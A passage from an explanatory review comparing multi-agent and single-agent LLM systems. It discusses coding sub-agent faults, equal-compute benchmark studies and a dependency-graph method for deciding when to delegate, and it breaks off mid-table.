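| Passing on context | 75 | Restarting failed work without its earlier findings (25) |

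The three largest patterns make up half of all the faults. Various forms of writing to the same files at the same time account for 213 faults, or 26.5%. They account for 63% of Codex's faults, probably because its main agent keeps writing while sub-agents work in the same directory. In one translation from C to Rust, Codex's main agent had already written and built the program when a sub-agent replaced two of its files with versions that assumed a different layout. The main agent noticed and spent time reconciling them.

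Claude Code more often ran out of time. One task was to rebuild tailspin, a tool that highlights log files. Claude Code's main agent began the program while a workflow sent sub-agents to investigate ten areas of tailspin's behaviour, then more sub-agents to criticise the findings. The sub-agents were still investigating at the deadline, and the program didn't compile. On the same task, Kimi Code sent 17 sub-agents to investigate and none to write code, and the run ended while its main agent was still planning. Its submission passed none of the 785 tests.

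In another failure, Kimi Code divided one library among five sub-agents, covering the documentation, example environments and several smaller modules, but left the core module unassigned. The submitted library passed no tests. Two of Claude Code's sub-agents once chose the same name for a temporary folder, so one unknowingly tested its work against the other's files.

Yan's conflicting decisions appear in these runs. While Kimi Code was building a file-handling library, the sub-agent writing the permissions function made it return a number, while the sub-agent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Agreeing on the interface beforehand would have prevented this. Yet Li and colleagues count only five cases of missing agreements between agents, and 23 in which a sub-agent's brief left out a requirement. The real number of conflicting decisions is probably higher, since mismatched assumptions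 are harder to spot in a log than an overwritten file. Some overwrites, like the one in Codex's Rust translation, also began with a disagreement about design. Still, running out of time was a common problem in this experiment, and Yan's post doesn't discuss it.

The counts don't measure how many tasks failed because of the faults. The Rust translation with the overwritten files passed its official test, and so did a Claude Code run that finished its program and then spent its last minutes waiting for a sub-agent it no longer needed.

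### Twenty sub-agents and one deadline

Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run on a ProgramBench task, which was to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, within 40 minutes. Seqtk consists of many separate commands, so the work is easy to divide. The main agent studied the original program, then wrote the build script and the shared code that reads sequence files and directs each request to the right command. It then assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents, told each which files to write, and asked them to compare their output with the original's. All 20 started within 11 seconds, 17.5 minutes into the run.

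The main agent then waited for the whole batch. It had assumed that sub-agents could run for two hours, three times as long as the entire task. Two sub-agents reported back after about five and nine minutes, but the main agent could not use their work while the other 18 were still running. The run ended at 40 minutes, and the harness stopped the remaining 18. Five of them had saved code without reporting that they were done. The submitted program compiled but lacked several commands, including seq, and passed 92 of 440 tests.

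The main agent divided the work sensibly, but it made a mistake in letting everything depend on the slowest of 20 sub-agents when it knew the deadline and still had to combine and test the result. It could have told the sub-agents to save a basic version early, or launched smaller batches and checked the results between them. Kimi Code's design made the mistake worse because its main agent can't keep working while the sub-agents run. A main agent that can, like Codex's, would have had a chance to notice the time.

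This was still one of Kimi Code's best results on ProgramBench, with 21% of the tests passed compared with an average of 1.7% with sub-agents and 1.5% without them. A missed deadline does less damage when the parts are independent, because a finished command works even if the others are missing.

### When sub-agents helped

Li and colleagues examined 131 pairs of runs and identified three ways that sub-agents help. In each pair, the run with sub-agents passed more tests, solved a task that the other didn't, or finished much faster without passing fewer tests.

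Kimi Code built a text-extraction library twice, once without sub-agents and once with eight that handled supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm. Both runs passed every test, but the run with sub-agents took under 8 minutes and the other took more than 12.

Two agents can also attempt the same problem, and the main agent can then choose one result or combine them. Codex and one of its sub-agents each wrote a replacement for the programming game Halite. The main agent combined the sub-agent's handling of maps with its own handling of messages, and the combined program passed 292 of 391 tests. The run without sub-agents produced a program that didn't compile.

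A sub-agent can also check an assumption while there is still time to correct it. In a set of security exercises from LoopsBench, a Codex sub-agent worked out a detail of the cryptography while the main agent wrote the rest. The main agent used that detail to fix its method and passed every check, but the run without sub-agents failed at least one.

In each case the main agent received the work in time and used it. But Li and colleagues chose these pairs because the runs with sub-agents had done better, so the pairs don't show how often delegation helps, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that two identical runs of an agent on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average in the share of tests passed. Li and colleagues ran each combination once. They report that Codex solved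 nine SWE-bench tasks only with sub-agents and nine others only without them. They take such results as a sign that delegation extends what an agent can do, but two runs of an unchanged agent might differ as much.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a single agent could get the benefit of independent checking. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. Telling a single agent, in one extra sentence, to try every feature of the original program before writing any code and to check each one before finishing raised its average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Much of the gain from sub-agents on these tasks therefore seems to have come from checks that the single agent had skipped. The extra sentence made little difference to two later models, one of which already worked much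 longer before stopping.

Sub-agents that work separately can also leave out the code that connects their parts. Lyu and colleagues had an agent rebuild the programming language Lua, and it gave each of the nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. The result failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. Of these, 69 needed two of the libraries to call back into the core of the language, and no agent had written the code for that.

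### Up to eighty agents building one game

Li and colleagues studied a main agent with its helpers, while Anthropic has tested groups of equals, giving them 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The groups had 10 to 80 agents, all running the same model. Each agent had its own virtual machine, so it couldn't overwrite another agent's files by accident, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. Conflicts arose when agents tried to merge their changes into the common version.

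Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that groups of coding agents merged. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, that share fell steeply as the group grew from 10 agents to 80. At 80 agents, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, and both left most of them unresolved. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent kept its files almost entirely to itself. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. The newer generation improved a lot, but most of its models did so by dividing the work so that agents rarely needed to coordinate, rather than by cooperating better.

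Changing the instructions made little difference. Anthropic tried a plain prompt, one that assigned teams such as programming, art and play-testing, and one that made a single agent the chief executive. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human could follow, so a high merge rate doesn't show that the product is good. The experiment also had no single agent building the same game for comparison, so it can't show whether the extra agents made the result better or worse.

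### How far the deadline and the models limit the findings

Li and colleagues state a time limit only for seqtk, 40 minutes, but their average runtimes suggest that it affected many other runs. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged between 38.7 and 40.1 minutes with and without sub-agents, so nearly all of their runs must have reached the limit. Claude Code passed 1.8% of the tests without sub-agents. Lyu and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the newer Claude Opus 5.5, up to four hours on ten ProgramBench tasks, and it passed 90.7% of the tests alone and 95.5% with sub-agents. The tasks and the model differ, but the gap is so large that the 40-minute results for these two products provide almost no evidence about whether delegation helps on ProgramBench.

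A short deadline hurts delegation more than solo work, because planning, briefing and merging take time that a single agent spends writing code. How much this matters depends on how the work is scored. On NL2Repo, whose tests check each module separately, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes with sub-agents, compared with 17% without them. On ProgramBench, whose tests run the whole program, sub-agents gave it no early lead, because no tests pass until the parts are connected.

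More time would probably remove many of the faults that Li and colleagues counted, especially the 154 cases of launching too much work. It would not prevent overwritten files, and Anthropic's groups abandoned conflicting changes even with 12 hours available. A deadline also can't easily explain Kimi Code's drop from 77% to 59% on SWE-bench Verified, because its runs there averaged only about 12 minutes. Claude Code's average run there rose from 17.5 to 27.8 minutes, so a deadline may have cut some of its runs short.

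Li and colleagues paired each product with only one model, so they can't tell whether Codex's restraint, for example, comes from the product or from GPT-5.4. Lyu and colleagues kept Codex and changed the model. On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents added 1.2 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5 with GPT-6 Sol and 4.7 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at 2.6 to 3.2 times the cost. More than half of the 4.7-point gain came from a single task. Lyu and colleagues argue that sub-agents help less on hard tasks as single agents get better at checking their own work. The average gain on the 16 hard tasks did fall across the three models, from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, but the median gain on the ten hard tasks in the random sample rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4, so it's unclear whether the benefit is shrinking.

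Claude Code's score dropped from 83% to 59% when Li and colleagues switched on a mode in which it writes workflows that can start dozens of sub-agents. Lyu and colleagues only added a sentence allowing it to delegate when useful. On six of the ten ProgramBench tasks it started at most two sub-agents, and its scores with and without permission were within 2 points of each other. On the other four it started between 4 and 13, and on three of those its score rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost. These are single runs, but they suggest that the drop Li and colleagues found reflects how readily their mode starts sub-agents, and that Claude Code with a milder instruction can often tell which tasks are worth dividing.

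## One agent against several at the same compute budget

Most reported gains from using several agents, like Anthropic's 90.2% improvement, come from comparisons in which the group also used more compute than the single agent. Comparisons at equal compute remove that advantage.

The outcome then depends on how the single agent uses its budget, since it can think for longer or attempt the task several times. *PACE* (2026) pools such comparisons. In one set, automatically designed groups of agents won 42% of comparisons against a model that answered once, but only 25% against a model that answered several times and kept its most common answer. Both baselines were the best scores observed for the single model, so both percentages are probably somewhat too low.

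### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group, most with three working agents.

| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task | Success rate | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
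| Centralised | A coordinating agent directs sub-agents and checks their results | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other until they agree | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinating agent directs sub-agents, which can also message each other | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The study tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of the models ran on all six benchmarks and one ran on only four, for a total of 260 configurations. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. Every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, and agents in a group had to share it.

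The budgets were not fully equal. The centralised group solved almost the same share of tasks as the single agent but only a third as many per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total, probably because its agents had to read each other's messages. This makes the groups' losses to the single agent more convincing than their gains over it.

The next table gives the single agent's score and the relative change with the best and worst group on each benchmark.

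| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
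| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The 80.8% relative gain on financial analysis is a rise in score from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent searched the news and then skimmed company filings, while the centralised group gave one sub-agent the regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, an agent can make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. The centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. Averaged over all benchmarks and groups, using several agents lowered the score by 0.3%.

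### Three patterns and how firm they are

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 coefficients to these results. It predicts the success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the number of extra turns. They identify three patterns from it.

They conclude that coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, because a group splits its budget and leaves each agent too little to use the tools well. Their evidence is a negative coefficient (−0.096, *p* = 0.002) on the product of efficiency and tool count, where efficiency is success divided by the relative number of turns. But a negative coefficient means that more efficient systems do relatively worse as the number of tools grows. The single agent is the most efficient system in the study, so the result seems to contradict their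 conclusion. The raw scores don't support the pattern either. The decentralised group beat the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and the centralised group did much worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, which has only two.

They also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Let *z* be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The estimated effect of adding agents is then proportional to

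0.040 − 0.236*z*

which is zero when *z* is 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a score of about 45%. The 0.040 could easily be zero (*p* = 0.49). The −0.236 looks solid in an ordinary test (*p* = 0.004), but *p* rises to 0.105 in a test that allows for configurations on the same benchmark resembling each other. They still call the effect robust, but the coefficient that survives the stricter test is the one on the single agent's score by itself. That coefficient is positive and shows only that some benchmarks are easier than others for every arrangement.

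The threshold also depends on how hard the study's benchmarks were. Single agents averaged about 46% across the study, and extra agents made almost no difference on average, so a straight line fitted to the data will cross zero somewhere near 46% unless it is almost flat.

They checked whether the threshold predicts if a single agent or a group will do better on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it did for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. But each pair had only 20 tasks, and the test compared the single agent with whichever of the four groups did best, and a developer can't know in advance which group that will be. Six models scored below 45% alone on Terminal-Bench, and with these the centralised group beat the single agent in two cases, tied in two and lost in two.

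The third pattern is that errors spread more in some arrangements than in others, by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under a coordinating agent. The factor is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already fails about half the tasks. The groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent. The factor had no detectable effect of its own on success in the regression (*p* = 0.66). Still, independent agents were the worst group on five of the six benchmarks, so it seems unwise to combine results that nobody has compared.

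### Predicting the best arrangement

To choose an arrangement for a new task, a developer enters the number of tools, the single agent's score on the task and the model's rating on a general capability index. The equation combines these with coordination figures for each arrangement, such as its extra turns, to predict a success rate for each of the five. The developer picks the arrangement with the highest rate. Kim and colleagues report that this identifies the best arrangement for 87% of configurations that were not used to fit the equation, compared with 54% for a predictive model that uses only capability and 20% for guessing.

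The predictor did worse with newer models. In a test on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which were in the original data, it recommended the hybrid group for all three and predicted a score of 56%. The hybrid groups scored between 39% and 44%, while the best groups, which were centralised or decentralised, scored between 48% and 50%. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid group did worse than the single agent, which scored 45%.

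The equation also explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates on held-out configurations. A much simpler version that uses only capability, tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

The results have weakened as the data have grown. The first version, posted in December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and explained 51% of the variation. Kim and colleagues have since added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and the coefficient behind the 45% threshold has shrunk from −0.408 to −0.236. A separate penalty for extra turns on tasks with many tools is −0.162 and clearly significant on the original four benchmarks, but −0.033 and indistinguishable from zero on all six.

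### Why one agent might be enough in theory

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as several. They use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that nobody can add information to a text by summarising it. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* a message that an agent writes from *C* and passes on. Then

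I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The reasoning is simple. Anyone who has *C* could write the message *M* themselves and then answer exactly as its recipient would. The best possible answer from *C* is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer from *M*. If a sub-agent's report to Ruth's agent leaves out the marathon, nobody can recover it from the report, whereas an agent that read the original page still has it in its context.

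However, a single agent can have the marathon in its context and still not notice it. Tran and Kiela state that their argument assumes the agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. They expect several agents to catch up when a single agent uses its context badly, for instance because the context is long or full of misleading material, or when the group spends more compute.

The assumption is strong because the theorem compares the best possible answers without limiting the compute needed to find them. By the same reasoning, thinking before answering could never help, since a model derives its thoughts from the question. Yet in Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single agent's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 42.7% when its thinking budget grew from 100 tokens to 5,000. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether one agent or several would do better on a limited budget.

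The theorem also assumes that each message comes from text the single agent has in its context. Sub-agents that search the web read pages the coordinating agent has never seen, so their reports can add information. The theorem then applies only to a single agent that has read all those pages. Tran and Kiela restrict their claims to reasoning over text without tools.

### Equal thinking tokens

The experiment used multi-hop questions, such as where the wife of a film's director was born, which require a chain of facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent received the whole thinking budget in one call, while each group split the same budget among its agents. In the sequential group, a planner divided the question into steps, one agent handled each step and passed its result to the next, and a final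 agent wrote the answer. Another group worked on separate subtasks in parallel. In a third, agents had roles such as solver, fact extractor and sceptic. The table shows the average accuracy over all four models and both sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% |
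| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% |

The single agent scored higher at every token limit except the lowest, where neither it nor the group could reason usefully. Its lead over the group with roles almost disappeared at the highest limit, but by then the group was using far more tokens. On one set of questions with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single Qwen3 agent used about 1,300 tokens on average, while the group with roles used about 4,900 and scored less than one point higher.

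Results at the lowest limit overstate the advantage of groups, because Gemini models can exceed the limit, which Google describes as a guide. On one set of questions with a limit of 100 thinking tokens, the sequential group running Gemini 2.5 Pro used 320 by Google's own count, while the single agent used 84. A developer who relied on the limit would have credited the group's arrangement with an advantage that came partly from extra thinking.

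Tran and Kiela also examined why the answers differed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential group was right on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and things. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also tended to wander from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer.

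One experiment tested the exception for poor use of context by damaging the agents' reasoning text before the final answer. When 30% of the words were replaced with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential group was clearly better. Masking words had a similar effect, but deleting them did not. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics lowered both scores, but the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Of the four kinds of damage, this is probably the closest to what a long web search puts in an agent's context, since real pages rarely consist mostly of random words. So the experiment shows that several agents can overtake one, but not that they do so under ordinary conditions.

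### Small models with a coordinating agent

A group of small agents can also compete with a larger model. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinating agent three sub-agents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The group used Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the larger single agent used the 32-billion version. All three systems below had tools, and in the group only the coordinating agent could think before acting.

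| Benchmark | 8B single agent | 8B group | 32B single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks that need tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* says in its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that small groups "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The full paper says only that they "can" do so, which fits the results better. The group beat the larger agent only in mathematics, tied on GAIA and narrowly lost on the rest. The mathematics scores are consistent with a set of 60 questions, on which the ten-point lead would be six questions.

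Matching a model four times the size is still impressive, especially as the group used between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens per question, while the 8B single agent used 19,500 with thinking enabled. With thinking disabled, the group took 7.9 seconds per question and the 32B agent took 32.9.

The saving comes from the group's memory. The coordinating agent works from a short summary of its plan, previous steps and results, while the single agent rereads its whole history at every step. Żywot and colleagues didn't give the single agent such a summary, so it isn't clear how much of the gain, if any, came from the sub-agents.

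They also found that sub-agent size hardly mattered once the coordinating agent could think. The 8B coordinating agent scored 23.0% on GAIA with sub-agents of 1.7 or 8 billion parameters and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion. Anthropic's tests on search questions also suggest that the coordinating agent matters more. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where a weak coordinating agent with strong sub-agents scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong one with weak sub-agents in all three model families. With 100 questions, any one of these gaps could be due to chance. The sub-agents' work may also differ between the studies, since running a piece of code takes less skill than searching.

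### Is an equal token budget the right comparison?

An equal-budget comparison helps to explain a gain from sub-agents, but a user may not care about the explanation. Sub-agents that use four times the tokens are worth using if they are right often enough to justify the cost and a single agent couldn't have done as well for the same money. The right comparison is therefore with the best single agent available at that cost, such as the coding agent that Lyu and colleagues told to check its own work.

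Whether two budgets are equal also depends on which tokens the experimenter counts. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a pilot study of customer-service agents in which a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the group for reading the same instructions several times, so Yang and Shi matched the tokens each system wrote. This leaves the group's extra reading out of the budget. Neither method matches the actual cost exactly, because providers charge different prices for reading and writing, and for different models.

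Some users care more about time, and a token count doesn't capture the speed that Anthropic's search agents gained by working in parallel. But more agents don't always save time. The *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for agents that handle industrial maintenance. The multi-agent tasks took the longest, even though they used only about half as many tokens as the single-agent tasks. The two sets of tasks were different, so the result doesn't show which arrangement is faster, but it does show that token counts are a poor measure of time.

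The most important limitation of these experiments is their small scale. Kim and colleagues gave each attempt about 4,800 reasoning tokens, and Tran and Kiela allowed at most 10,000, both of which fit easily in one context window. The search and coding agents in the earlier sections often used millions of tokens. A single agent may be unable to use that many well, though newer ones such as Opus 5 do better.

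Where context isn't a problem, a single agent matches or beats a group in most equal-budget comparisons. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), the two differed by 1.5 points with equal numbers of model calls, which is well within chance (*p* = 0.80). Even with two to three times the compute, the group only tied. One exception is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), in which groups that exchanged answers scored 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than repeated sampling from one model at comparable compute.

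### Does the 45% threshold carry over?

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. They compared a single agent with a group of three (a coordinating agent, a database agent and a policy adviser), using six small and mid-sized models in about 7,950 conversations. They published their plan before the test. The group scored 28 points lower on average across the main comparisons. In two cases the single agent was weak enough that, by the threshold, the group should have done better, but the group scored 13 and 22 points lower. With its token limit removed, the group at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

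The results were too scattered to show whether the group's disadvantage depended on the single agent's score, so they don't refute the idea that groups help less as single agents improve. The group was also handicapped, because its coordinating agent planned without seeing the tool descriptions and its database agent failed to follow exactly about three quarters of its orders to change records. A better-built group would probably have lost by less, but a low single-agent score isn't enough to make a group worthwhile.

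The coding experiment by Li and colleagues roughly tests the threshold with newer models, although its budgets weren't equal. Leaving out ProgramBench, where no tasks were solved, the threshold predicts the direction of the change in eight of the twelve combinations of product and benchmark. It is wrong in two, and the score didn't change in the other two. Two of the eight correct predictions are for gains of only one or two tasks out of 150. In one of the two wrong predictions, on RepoZero, Claude Code scored just under the threshold alone and 16 points lower with sub-agents.

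The 45% threshold applies to a model's score on a particular set of tasks, so the same model can be above it on one benchmark and below it on another. As models improve, they pass the threshold on old benchmarks, and developers then write harder ones. A developer can still learn something by running a single agent on a sample of their own tasks. If it solves nearly all of them, sub-agents can't improve its accuracy much, though they may still save time. If it fails most of them, the score alone isn't enough to tell whether more agents would help. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent scored about 35% on financial analysis and 34% on command-line work, yet the best group of agents improved on the single agent by 80.8% in financial analysis and only 1.7% in command-line work.

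## Choosing by how the steps of a task depend on each other

In Kim and colleagues' study, extra agents helped less with command-line work than with financial analysis, probably because the steps of command-line work depend more heavily on each other. In *Rethinking Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to turn this into a general rule of splitting a task where a single link joins two parts of it, and otherwise leaving it to one agent. They also built SAIGE, a system designed to follow the rule while it works.

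### Dependency graphs and bridges

Yuan and colleagues treat a finished task as a sequence of steps, called a trajectory. Each step consists of what the agent observed and what it then did. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's history would make the later action clearly worse. In symbols, step *t* depends on step *i* when

*Q*(action *t*, history without step *i*) < *Q*(action *t*, full history) − *δ*

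where *Q* is the expected value of taking the action with that history, and *δ* is a threshold that screens out trivial differences.

The dependency graph has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every later step that depends on it. The arrows all point forward in time, so the graph has no loops. Yuan and colleagues also assume that every step except the last contributes to some later step, so the graph is in one piece. A bridge edge, or bridge, is an arrow whose removal would split the graph in two.

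Suppose Ruth's agent spends five steps working out from her accounts how much she can spend per guest, then five steps looking for restaurants at that price. If the search needs only the price from the accounts, the arrow that carries it is a bridge. If the search also needs the deposit Ruth paid last year, which the agent found at a different step, two arrows connect the two parts and neither is a bridge.

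The test can miss a dependency when the history contains the same fact twice. If two web pages give the restaurant's phone number, the agent can still make the call after deleting either page, so the call appears to depend on neither.

### What a split saves

Yuan and colleagues measure context cost as the amount of earlier text that agents reread. For an agent that carries out *T* steps of a task, the cost is

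cost = Σₜ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ *c*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *c*(*xₚ*) × (*T* − *q* + 1)

where *c*(*xᵢ*) is the length of step *i*. The first part adds up the agent's own earlier steps, which it rereads at every step. The second part has one term for each bridge coming in from another agent's work. It is the length of the imported step *xₚ* multiplied by the number of steps that carry it, starting from step *q*, where the agent first needs it. A single agent that does the whole task has no incoming bridges, so its second part is zero.

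If each of Ruth's ten steps is one unit long, a single agent rereads nothing at the first step, one unit at the second, and so on up to nine at the tenth, for a total of 45. If one agent does the five accounts steps and another does the five search steps, each rereads 10 units of its own work. The second agent also rereads the price at each of its five steps, which adds 5 units and brings the total to 25. If it needed the price only from its fourth step, the price would add 2 units instead of 5.

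Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a trajectory at a bridge never raises this cost. A single agent carries everything from the first part through every step of the second. After the split, the second agent carries only one step from the first part, the one the bridge comes from, and only from the point where it needs that step. The same argument applies to each further bridge, so splitting at all of them can't raise the cost.

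The saving shrinks as more links cross the split. If the restaurant search needs three of the first five steps from the start, the total is 35. If it needs all five, the total is 45, the same as without a split. As long as each step is copied across only once, the second agent never rereads more than a single agent would have, so no split raises the total, whether or not the links it cuts are bridges. The formula therefore doesn't explain why one agent should keep tightly linked work.

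A better explanation is that the agent writing the brief has to know which facts the second agent needs. Suppose it remembers each one 95% of the time. If the second agent needs five facts, the brief is complete about 77% of the time, and if it needs ten, about 60%. A single agent doesn't have to choose which facts to pass on, since everything it has read is still in its context.

Bridges are also a poor guide to speed. In a chain of ten steps where each uses only the result of the one before, every link is a bridge. Ten agents doing one step each would reread 9 units instead of 45, but each would have to wait for the previous one to finish, and each would need a brief. So a bridge shows where work can be isolated, but not whether the part beyond it is large enough to justify a handoff.

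### Caching and compression

Yuan and colleagues ran their experiments on Codex, which resends the whole history at every step. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that when a request begins with an exact copy of the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. Codex's developers take care to preserve this match, which can break if, for example, the available tools change mid-conversation.

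Caching reduces the savings from splitting a task. If rereading cached text costs a tenth of the full price, the split in the example saves 16% instead of 44%. The agents read 9 units for the first time under either arrangement. The single agent also rereads 36 units from the cache, while the two agents together reread 16, so the total costs are equivalent to reading 12.6 and 10.6 units at full price.

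Codex also compresses a conversation automatically once it passes a set length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves this out. A single agent that compresses its history no longer keeps every step in its context until the end, though it may lose details it needs later.

### Predicting bridges during the work

An agent can draw the dependency graph only after it has finished the task, but it has to decide whether to delegate before then. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe delegation as predicting bridges from the steps taken so far.

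SAIGE starts with one agent working on the whole task. When it judges that a piece of the work could be done independently, given a summary of limited length, it starts a sub-agent with a self-contained brief. Otherwise it carries on alone. Each agent writes down its result when it finishes, and other agents search these results as needed. This avoids loading every result at the start, which would cost more by the formula, and lets an agent look up something nobody expected it to need.

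Other systems plan more of the work in advance. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager draws up a graph of subtasks before any work begins. It starts sub-agents on the subtasks whose prerequisites are complete, up to a set number at a time, and can revise the graph as results come in. This makes it easy to run independent subtasks at the same time, but the manager has the least information when it writes the first plan.

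An agent plausibly predicts bridges more reliably if it does so gradually, as it sees more of the task, than if it predicts them all at the start. Yuan and colleagues offer a short proof of this, but it shows only that a full set of predictions is more likely to be right if the earlier ones were right. That is true of any series of guesses, whenever they are made, so the proof doesn't establish that predicting gradually is more reliable.

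A wrong prediction about dependencies can leave agents stuck, as happened when agents tried to build the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The correct build settings depend on how the simulator arranges its memory, but the agents' plan didn't link the two. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked. Yuan and colleagues call this a local deadlock and describe the missing link as a bridge. It probably isn't a bridge by their own definition, because the build settings also depend on another fact from the same simulator file, so two paths join the parts. Having two links is more dangerous, because a plan that contains only one of them can look complete.

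### Results on four benchmarks

The experiments compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing multi-agent methods. TDAG divides a task, generates a sub-agent for each part and adjusts the remaining parts as results arrive. DynTaskMAS builds a graph of tasks and runs them in parallel where it can. In Graph-of-Agents (GoA), agents answer and then refine each other's answers. Every method ran on Codex with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The multi-agent methods could use at most four agents, and sub-agents couldn't start sub-agents of their own.

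Yuan and colleagues class Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, and NL2Repo as tightly linked, because later steps keep using files and outputs from earlier ones. They class Deep Research Bench II, which tests writing research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay, which tests everyday assistant tasks, as loosely linked. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
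|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| TDAG | 71.5 | 47.4 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
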